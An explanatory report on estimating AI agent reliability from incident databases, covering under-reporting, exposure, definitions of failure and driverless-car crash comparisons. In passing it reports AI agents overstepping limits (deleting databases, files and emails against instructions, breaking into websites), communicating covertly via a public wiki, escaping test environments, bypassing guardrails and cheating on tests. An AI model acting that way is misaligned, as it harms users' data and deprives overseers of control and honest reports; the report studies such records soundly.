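# Estimating AI reliability from deployment records with uneven reporting

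## What must be known before a record gives a failure rate?

A deployment record is the set of failures that people have reported for a system over some period of real use, along with any information about how much the system was used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such records helped make aviation, nuclear power and medicine safer. Developers and customers now cite such records for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools such as a browser or a company's database. A typical claim is that an agent fails about once in 100,000 sessions, because users have reported ten failures in the million sessions it has completed.

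That conclusion holds only if somebody reported every failure. It also depends on what users counted as a failure, and on whether the agent could have failed that way in all of the million sessions.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define AI reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions. When a developer replaces the model, rewrites the prompt or grants new permissions, earlier results may no longer apply, so a year-long record may combine several different systems under one product name.

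### The central formula

Four terms recur in everything that follows. A *failure* is an event that meets a stated definition of the system going wrong, for example "the agent deleted a file that nobody had asked it to delete". *Exposure* is the amount of use in which that failure could have happened, in sessions, tasks, miles or some other unit. The *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reported them. The *reporting probability* is the chance that a failure which happened appears in the record at hand. One line connects them:

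> expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

The estimated failure rate is the number of reports divided by the product of the exposure and the reporting probability. For the ten reports in a million sessions, if half of all failures reach the record, the failure rate is 10 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.5), or 20 per million sessions. If one failure in a hundred reaches it, the same ten reports give a rate of 1,000 per million, which is fifty times higher.

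Statisticians call this the problem of under-reported counts and have studied it in data on tuberculosis, traffic accidents and absence from work. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model in two steps. First, failures occur according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with mean *λ*. Then each failure enters the record with probability *p*. The reported count also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean *λp*, so it can be used to estimate the product *λp* but not *λ* or *p* separately. Many failures that are seldom reported can therefore produce the same counts as a few failures that are usually reported, and the counts are always consistent with *p* = 1, which gives the lowest failure rate.

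A longer record does not separate the event rate *λ* from the reporting probability *p*. A thousand reports in a hundred million sessions would determine their product quite precisely, but many combinations of *λ* and *p* would still fit. Treating every reporting probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely does not solve the problem either. According to *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024), combining that assumption with a standard noncommittal one about the event rate makes the expected event rate infinite, because reporting probabilities close to zero remain possible and each implies a vast number of unseen events. The analyst needs outside information about reporting, for instance from checking a random sample of unflagged cases.

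The probability that a failure is reported can be very small. Extrapolating from OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. When they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news coverage, they found two such cases. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Even if it is a hundred times too high, the database held fewer than one in ten thousand of these failures.

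### Finding the exposure

Ignoring exposure, such as miles driven, can reverse a ranking. Pan and colleagues reanalysed California's data on driverless-car tests from December 2017 to November 2019. They looked at disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Of the four companies, Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 over roughly 2.7 million miles, while Zoox had 58 over fewer than 100,000 miles. Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements (43) but the second-highest rate.

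California's testers reported their mileage, but outsiders rarely have comparable data for AI agents. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, nobody publishes how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. Analysts instead use what *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls exposure proxies, stand-in measures of use that let them convert a raw count into a rate. Web traffic and survey answers can serve as proxies, but they make the denominator uncertain as well as the count.

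A failure rate also depends on the unit of use. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 tool calls. About one session in 1,000 will go wrong if sessions last ten calls, and about one in 50 if they last 200. If the agent takes on longer jobs, its failure rate per session can therefore rise while its rate per call stays the same. The total should include only use in which the failure was possible. Counting sessions in which the agent could not delete anything, for example, would understate the rate of unwanted deletions.

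### Secrecy, under-reporting and differing definitions

Secrecy means that an organisation knows about a failure and keeps it out of the record. This lowers the reporting probability, and if the organisation also withholds its usage figures, the exposure is unknown too. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The company replied that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such episodes.

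The law does little to supply the missing information. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue for stronger information-sharing rules after another case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union, California and New York require reports to the authorities but don't require anyone to make them public.

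On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Ten days later Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or done something similar. Dividing the first number by the second does not give a reporting probability, because the larger count covers two companies, mixes real use with internal tests (some of which set out to provoke misbehaviour), and includes failed attempts. Mills also reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a low failure rate could produce a total of that size. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that the public reports were a small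 selection from a much larger set, whose size outsiders did not know.

Failures can also go unreported when nobody conceals them. A user may just try again, an error may sit unnoticed in a spreadsheet, or journalists may not think the story worth writing. These omissions lower the reporting probability by different amounts for different systems. Databases that depend on the media over-represent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data. The reporting probability can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public attention to AI raises news-based counts, while familiarity lowers them by making each mishap less newsworthy. It says the second effect probably dominates.

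Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which can make careful companies look less reliable. Suppose two companies' agents fail equally often, but one company catches and logs 80% of the failures and the other 10%. The first will show eight times as many, and a buyer who compares raw counts will pick the company that detects fewer of its failures. Reporting delays also hide failures over short periods. Reports can arrive days or months after the events, so the most recent weeks of a record nearly always show too few failures.

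A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. If one company counts every wrong answer and another counts only lost data, their records estimate different quantities, and correcting for missing reports will not make them comparable. Counting can also be inconsistent within a single collection. Some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of harmful events and others cover only one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, gives a coordinated malware campaign one entry however many victims it had, and states that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail.

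The probability that a failure is reported also depends on how failure is defined. A newspaper is far more likely to report a death than a mistaken refund, so narrowing the definition to serious events usually raises the share of failures that the record captures. A reporting probability measured for one definition may therefore be wrong for another.

### Updating an estimate with a record

Even when the definition, the exposure and the reporting probability are settled, a short record leaves the failure rate uncertain. Two failures in 9,000 sessions could come by chance from an agent whose true failure rate is twice that, or half. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty by using a probability distribution for the failure rate instead of a single number. The *prior* is the distribution before the forecaster takes the record into account, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards.

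For counts of failures, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, because a forecaster can read it as an imaginary earlier record of *a* failures in *b* sessions, with mean *a*/*b*. To update it with a real record of *x* failures in *n* sessions, in which every failure was visible, add the two records together:

> posterior mean = (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*b* + *n*)

As a function of the failure rate *r*, the gamma prior is proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) · e^(−*br*), and the Poisson probability of seeing *x* failures is proportional to *r*^*x* · e^(−*nr*). Their product is proportional to *r*^(*a*+*x*−1) · e^(−(*b*+*n*)*r*). This is another gamma distribution, now with *a* + *x* failures in *b* + *n* sessions.

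Suppose a forecaster expects about one failure in 1,000 sessions, based on experience with similar agents, and gives that experience the same weight as 1,000 observed sessions. A fully reported record then shows two failures in 9,000 sessions. The posterior mean is (1 + 2) ÷ (1,000 + 9,000), or 3 failures per 10,000 sessions. This lies between the prior's 10 per 10,000 and the record's 2.2, and is much closer to the record's rate because the record supplies nine-tenths of the sessions. The uncertainty is still wide, with a 95% posterior interval from about 0.6 to 7.2 failures per 10,000 sessions.

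Incomplete reporting reduces the effective exposure. If only one failure in ten reaches the record, 9,000 sessions count as 900 fully observed ones, and the mean becomes 3 ÷ 1,900, or about 16 in 10,000. That is about five times the earlier figure rather than ten, because the prior has more weight relative to the smaller record. This calculation assumes the reporting rate is known. A forecaster who is unsure of it has to average over a range of values, which widens the interval.

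The Poisson model also assumes that failures arrive independently and at a steady rate, and neither assumption fits agents well. One bad update can break thousands of sessions on the same afternoon. In the driverless-car data, Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model allows, and Pony AI's about three times as much. After correcting for this extra variation, Waymo's slight apparent improvement per mile could no longer be distinguished from no change. When failures cluster, a record contains less information than its length suggests, so the intervals from the simple update are too narrow.

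### Severity and consistency

An average failure rate counts every failure equally, whatever its severity. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, and severity can affect the result far more than probability. Suppose two agents each fail in 3 sessions out of 10,000. Every failure of the first costs $10. The second is the same except that one failure in a hundred wipes a database, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss per session is 0.3 cents for the first agent and $3 for the second. Yet a record of 9,000 sessions would almost certainly contain no wiped database, since the expected number is 0.027, and the two agents would look identical. Replit's coding assistant did delete a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this case among others to motivate their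 measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. One agent might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both fail 10% of the time. But if each does a randomly chosen task five times, the first gets all five right with probability 90% and the second with probability 59%. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by taking the success rate *s* on each task, computing (2*s* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of airline customer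 service. Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

A forecaster can apply the second agent's 10% failure rate to a new customer, whatever the customer's work. The first agent's 10% reflects the mix of tasks in the old record, so that agent will fail nearly every time for a customer whose work falls mainly in the bad tenth.

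## Which AI failures reach public incident databases?

Forecasters without access to company logs usually turn to public incident databases, which contain a small and unrepresentative share of AI failures. Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters that a failure must pass to appear in a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Anthropic's Claude a routine editing task, and Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and the syllabus. The files turned out to be recoverable. The incident made the news in November 2026 and has an entry in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles from news coverage.

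*Detection* was easy, because people notice when a year of notes is missing. If Claude had changed one date in the syllabus, the error might have gone unnoticed all term. *Attribution* requires someone to recognise that an AI system caused the harm. Baude had set Claude to work on the documents, but a person whose files vanish overnight from a shared drive may blame a colleague or a syncing fault. Even victims who know that an AI agent was responsible may not know which one. In late October 2026, during tests by the safety company Trajectory Labs, agents attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The AI Incident Database lists Epoch's account, which names no model or developer because Epoch had not verified which were involved.

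*Recording* means that someone creates a record of the harm, such as a log or a complaint, and the record survives. *Disclosure* means that the record reaches someone who reports it. Companies rarely report incidents in their securities filings. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the US filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33, or less than 2%. *Capture* means that the database picks up the report. The OECD's monitor requires coverage in a news outlet it follows. *Scope* means that the report fits the database's definition of an incident. The monitor's automated classification counted Baude's case as an incident on the grounds that harm had occurred even though recovery was possible.

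A failure's reporting probability is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. Modest differences at each filter therefore multiply into large differences overall. With six filters, a dramatic failure that has a 90% chance at each one reaches the database 53% of the time. A dull failure that has a 30% chance at each one gets there 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 cases. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain more than 700 times as many dramatic failures.

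According to Mengesha and colleagues, the failures most likely to reach public incident databases are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to publicise what happened. Their examples include a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. Failures revealed by lawsuits or academic surveys have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, widespread harms seldom reach the databases. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people in certain postcodes for years, and its owner might replace it before anybody identifies the pattern.

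Everyday agent failures, such as a badly edited file, mostly resemble this last group, because each one is small and few people would think to tell a journalist about it. The deletions that do reach the databases can involve people with unusual access to an audience. Besides Baude, these people include Meta's director of AI alignment, whose emails an agent reportedly tried to delete despite commands to stop. The same loss would be much less likely to appear in a database if it happened to someone with no public profile.

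### How the two main databases are built

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, drew its first entries from web searches. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took search terms from a list of links and opened promising results on the first three pages of Google. The same document advises readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents known within the industry.

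The database now depends on volunteers, who send in articles for human editors to check and group into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions, and most contributors had come across the incidents by chance in their reading. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828, although entry numbers don't give an exact count of incidents.

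The OECD's monitor relies much more on automation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an *incident* if an AI system led to harm, or a *hazard* if it could plausibly do so, and the monitor discards unrelated events. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, a total of 14,530. In November 2026 the OECD put the total at about 18,935.

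At the time of that count, the monitor listed more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference comes from duplicates. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries. For example, an entry dated November 10, 2026, concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department's website in June. It appeared because the government had announced a new AI regulator in response to the break-in. If the monitor already had an entry from the first reports, it counted the same failure twice.

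News of an incident often appears long after the event. For many of its incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* gives both the date the harm began and the date under which a database listed the incident. The database date was a median of 117 days later.

Another reason is that the monitor picks up composite stories, which describe a pattern or a possible danger instead of a single failure of a particular AI system. One recent entry, classed as a hazard, is a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to automation over 15 years. Another, classed as an incident, is a survey in which 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI were later asked to return.

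Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates and composite stories when they searched both databases for harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. For 2025, the OECD's monitor returned 77 matches, but only three cases, with four people harmed, remained after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates. The smaller AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, six of which were distinct cases. The researchers searched the monitor with preset filters, which may have excluded some cases.

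Human editing doesn't make the counts uniform either. Of the other six matches in the AI Incident Database, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that all 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two of the composite stories, one of which covered an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

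Duplicates and composite stories explain only part of the difference in size. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both databases with a third, the manually curated AIAAIC Repository, and used language models to remove OECD entries in which no harm had occurred and to merge records of the same event, including later lawsuits and investigations. Of the 9,001 incidents since 2016 that remained, 2,872 came from the two manually curated databases and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. Some duplicates probably remain, because the models were instructed to keep records separate when a match was uncertain. Still, a system that scans the world's news every day seems to find many incidents that volunteers miss.

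A forecaster should not treat agreement between databases as independent confirmation. The two main databases probably share many sources, so a failure that never makes the news is likely to be missing from both. Other collections reuse the same entries. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for instance, uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database into categories.

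### Which stories the news and the editors favour

News coverage affects which kinds of failure appear in these databases, as well as how many. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how shares of coverage shift between themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

Language also matters, because a failure can be public knowledge in one country but missing from an international database. Atherton (2026), an editor of the AI Incident Database, describes an example in *AI Incident Roundup*. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time, and found earlier events that media elsewhere had largely ignored. These events had passed the first four filters but were not captured until an editor searched for them. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the database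 added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company.

Most of the material in these databases is not about the reliability of agents. Of the 9,001 incidents in the combined set, 43% involve people misusing AI, for instance to run scams, and only 13% fall under failures and limitations of the AI system itself. Atherton describes 148 entries, of which 11 belong to a group covering agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In some of those 11, the AI did what an attacker wanted.

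### Collections of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* covers agents specifically and looks beyond the news. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. Each record has a source and a quotation to support it. The registry also separates events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible:

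| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm. That share depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same small share causing harm, the overall figure would have been 24%, even with no change in how agents behave. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself.

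The same effect can create a misleading link between autonomy and harm. Among those 336 records, 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve actual harm. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants describe vulnerabilities or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in 6 of 7 about assistants and 30 of 33 about autonomous agents, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases.

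The curators say the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, because it contains no exposure data and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it. The searches were in English, and safeguards that worked are seldom reported. The curators also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and label failures.

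A shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It describes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, companies shared two anonymously, and 24 came from public documents. Of the public cases, three came from an OpenAI blog post and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the testing and behaviour of its new models. Thirteen of those 21 concerned a single model, Mythos Preview.

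METR's list doesn't show how often each developer's agents misbehave, even though it has seven times as many incidents for Anthropic's agents as for OpenAI's and hardly any for other developers'. METR had an AI agent search public documents, and included every individual incident that they described in enough detail. A developer that investigates its agents' misbehaviour and describes each episode in a paragraph will therefore add many entries, while one that only mentions "occasional overreach", or never looked, will add none. As a result, the most open developer can have the most entries even if its agents fail less often than anyone else's.

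The list does not show that Anthropic's agents are safer, either. Comparing developers would require similar monitoring of similar use and the same rule for deciding what to publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not have been detected and listed, so the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that they do not happen.

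### Has anyone tested the databases' coverage?

A direct test of a database's coverage would take a fuller list of failures, such as a company's complete internal log, and count how many of them the database contains. The resulting fraction would measure the probability that a failure is reported, at least for one company and one definition of failure. No published study appears to have done this for the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor. Studies of the databases describe their biases but don't measure how many failures are missing.

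Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for self-harm conversations suggests that incident databases capture extremely few of them, but it provides no list of cases to check against a database. The search in Kosovo compared the database with the local press and found missing events, but Atherton does not say what share of the locally reported cases the database already held.

METR's list is a small example where part of the fuller total is known. METR found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated during its tests, and listed the 18 incidents from those tests that seemed most interesting. Fewer than one in five of the known cases therefore became public entries, even though METR had good reason to publish. This share reflects one organisation's editorial choice, so it would be a poor estimate of the reporting probability elsewhere. Researchers could also estimate the number of missing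 cases from the overlap between databases, but shared sources would make that estimate less reliable.

### What incident databases are good for

Incident databases are most reliable for setting a lower bound on failures. If a forecaster finds 20 verified, distinct cases of agents deleting users' files, at least 20 such failures happened. Dividing that count by an upper bound on the number of sessions gives a lower bound on the failure rate. If the agents ran at most 100 million sessions over the same period, the rate was at least 0.2 per million sessions. The calculation needs an upper bound on sessions because underestimating them would make this lower bound too high.

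The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms, so a forecaster who counts its entries needs to check whether each event happened and whether AI caused it, and to remove duplicates and composite stories. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This argument is weakest for rare, shocking events such as deaths, because the news may report most cases and cover each one for months, so duplicates could outnumber missing cases.

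A valid lower bound may still be too low to affect a forecast. Mengesha and colleagues propose a statistical model that rules out any estimate of total harm below the recorded count. They find that this usually makes little difference at current reporting levels, because the count is far below the estimate.

Databases are more informative about which kinds of failure can occur, since one well-documented case shows that a failure is possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* uses its records to check a widely used security test, InjecAgent. In all 1,054 of the test's cases, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But the registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published things without being told to. An agent could pass every case in InjecAgent and still be prone to those failures. A forecaster can use such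 a list to decide which failures to define and look for in an agent's own logs, where the exposure may be known.

The causes of AI incidents are hard to establish. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news reports seldom contain enough technical detail to help other developers avoid the same mistake. The AI Incident Database has invited companies to supply the missing details since 2023, but only 5.8% of incidents added after that had any official response. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of incidents is unavoidable.

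Official investigations can provide much more information. Richards and colleagues point to a 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the organisation's culture, largely because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Few agent failures receive a comparable investigation. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not show whether a safeguard held or failed.

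## How much does the definition of a failure change the result?

One record of driverless-car driving gives a crash rate nearly twice that of human drivers or about an eighth of it, depending on what counts as a crash. Researchers have spent years reconciling those definitions. Nobody has done the same for AI agents, and the databases and laws that cover agents treat even a simple event in different ways.

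### One deletion under five definitions

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer list, and the agent deletes the records of all 40,000 customers. The shop restores most of them from a backup the next day, but it loses a week of orders and complains in the press.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The deletion qualifies once someone submits a public report and an editor accepts it. If the shop had stopped the agent in time, the attempt could still qualify as a near harm.

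The OECD's definition requires that an AI system contributed, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Lost orders and records plausibly qualify, since the OECD's monitor counted Baude's deleted lecture notes even though they were recoverable. If the shop had stopped the agent before it caused harm, the event would be a hazard instead.

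The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, *serious incident*. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A week of lost orders would probably not qualify, though it might if the shop went out of business. A lawyer could also argue that losing customers' personal data breached their right to data protection. Even if an incident qualifies, only some providers have to report it, chiefly those of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and of the most capable general-purpose models.

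California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models and use the term *critical safety incident*. New York's definition, which closely follows California's, includes deaths and injuries that result from a loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The shop's loss is far below these thresholds. Hiding the deletion from the shop would not qualify either, because the clause concerns deception of the developer.

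| Definition | Least serious event covered | Does the deletion count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Alleged near harm | Yes, once an editor accepts a public report |
| OECD: incident | Actual harm, including to property | Yes |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Serious harm, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Probably not |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Injury from loss of control, or dangerous deception of the developer | No |
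| New York RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Nearly the same as California's | No |

A developer whose agents wiped a thousand such customer lists in a year could therefore truthfully say it had no critical safety incidents to report in California or New York. Legislators wrote those laws with catastrophes in mind, so a clean record under them is very weak evidence of everyday reliability.

Some definitions depend on what the agent did rather than the harm it caused. METR's list covers steps clearly against the user's intention, so an unwanted deletion could qualify even if the shop lost nothing. If the shop had mistakenly told the agent to delete every record, the deletion would cause the same loss but would not belong on METR's list.

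### Why raw crash reports and police records don't match

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that the order initially covered any physical contact. People generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, typically $1,000. Many don't report even those crashes, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives fear of higher insurance premiums as one reason. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the US research body that carried out Teoh and colleagues' study.)

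Counts under the order therefore include events that few people would call crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) lists every reported crash in Waymo's first 7.14 million miles with nobody at the wheel. These include a car hitting a cardboard box and cars scraping their undersides while entering parking lots.

The paper compares Waymo's San Francisco record, 1.76 million miles up to October 2023, with human drivers under several definitions:

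| What counts as a crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported contact, against ride-hail drivers in cars fitted with sensors | 19.4 | 64.9 | 0.30 |
| Any damage or injury, against police records scaled up for unreported crashes | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.57 |
| The same, without Waymo's contacts that changed a vehicle's speed by under 1 mph | 8.0 | 10.5 | 0.76 |
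| Crashes reported to the police | 1.7 | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| Crashes with an injury, against police records scaled up for unreported crashes | 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.10 |

Waymo's cars look 57% worse than human drivers in one row and 90% better in another. Small numbers explain part of this spread, since the last row is based on a single injury crash and the middle two results are consistent with no difference. But most of the spread comes from the definitions. The sensor-based figure for human drivers is more than six times the scaled-up police figure, partly because the sensor study counted some events that caused no damage, such as hitting a kerb.

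*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used another source for San Francisco, the crashes that ride-hailing companies reported to a California regulator. Human drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1. Kusano and colleagues note that the regulator's threshold for a reportable crash is unclear, so it is hard to say which row of the table this comparison belongs in.

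The worst mismatch compares every contact that a company reports with only police-reported crashes for human drivers. Kusano and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Cummings that did this and concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as people. The rates were 16.5 per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 4.1 for human drivers nationwide. Both rates can be accurate, but they count different kinds of events, so their ratio doesn't measure how Waymo's driving compares with people's.

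NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, bringing it closer to the one for police reports. Raw counts from before and after that date therefore use different definitions of a reportable crash. A drop in reports in the months after the change would not by itself show that the cars had become safer.

### The IIHS comparison

Teoh and colleagues tried to narrow the company reports to crashes comparable with those in police records. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. These described 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed several reports on one crash and sometimes two firms, such as Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report the same one. The researchers removed 239 incidents that took place off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or weren't crashes, and two more that lacked descriptions, which left 736.

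For each of these, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand, which might lead someone to report a trivial bump. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but they did not count a complaint of pain if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, so about 22% were possibly reportable.

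This question excludes both crashes below the legal reporting threshold and crashes that people are legally required to report but usually don't. The researchers therefore didn't have to estimate how many human crashes were missing from police records, but they did have to rely on their own judgement of what people do.

Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 possibly reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding motorways, had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

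The 68% figure includes the "maybe" cases, a choice that counts against Waymo. The published counts also allow narrower and wider versions:

| Waymo's driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

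The bottom row repeats the mismatch in Cummings's comparison, so it isn't a reasonable upper estimate. The first two rows better show how much the researchers' judgement matters. Their judgement changes Waymo's estimated crash rate by a factor of 2.5, but not the conclusion that it is below the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They conclude that the true number reported to the police may be even lower than their estimate, but the percentages don't clearly support this. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, compared with the 159 they classed as possibly reportable. Police involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report, and police may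 be more likely to attend when a robotaxi is involved, but the check still doesn't show that the method overcounts. An error of this size would make little difference to the 68%.

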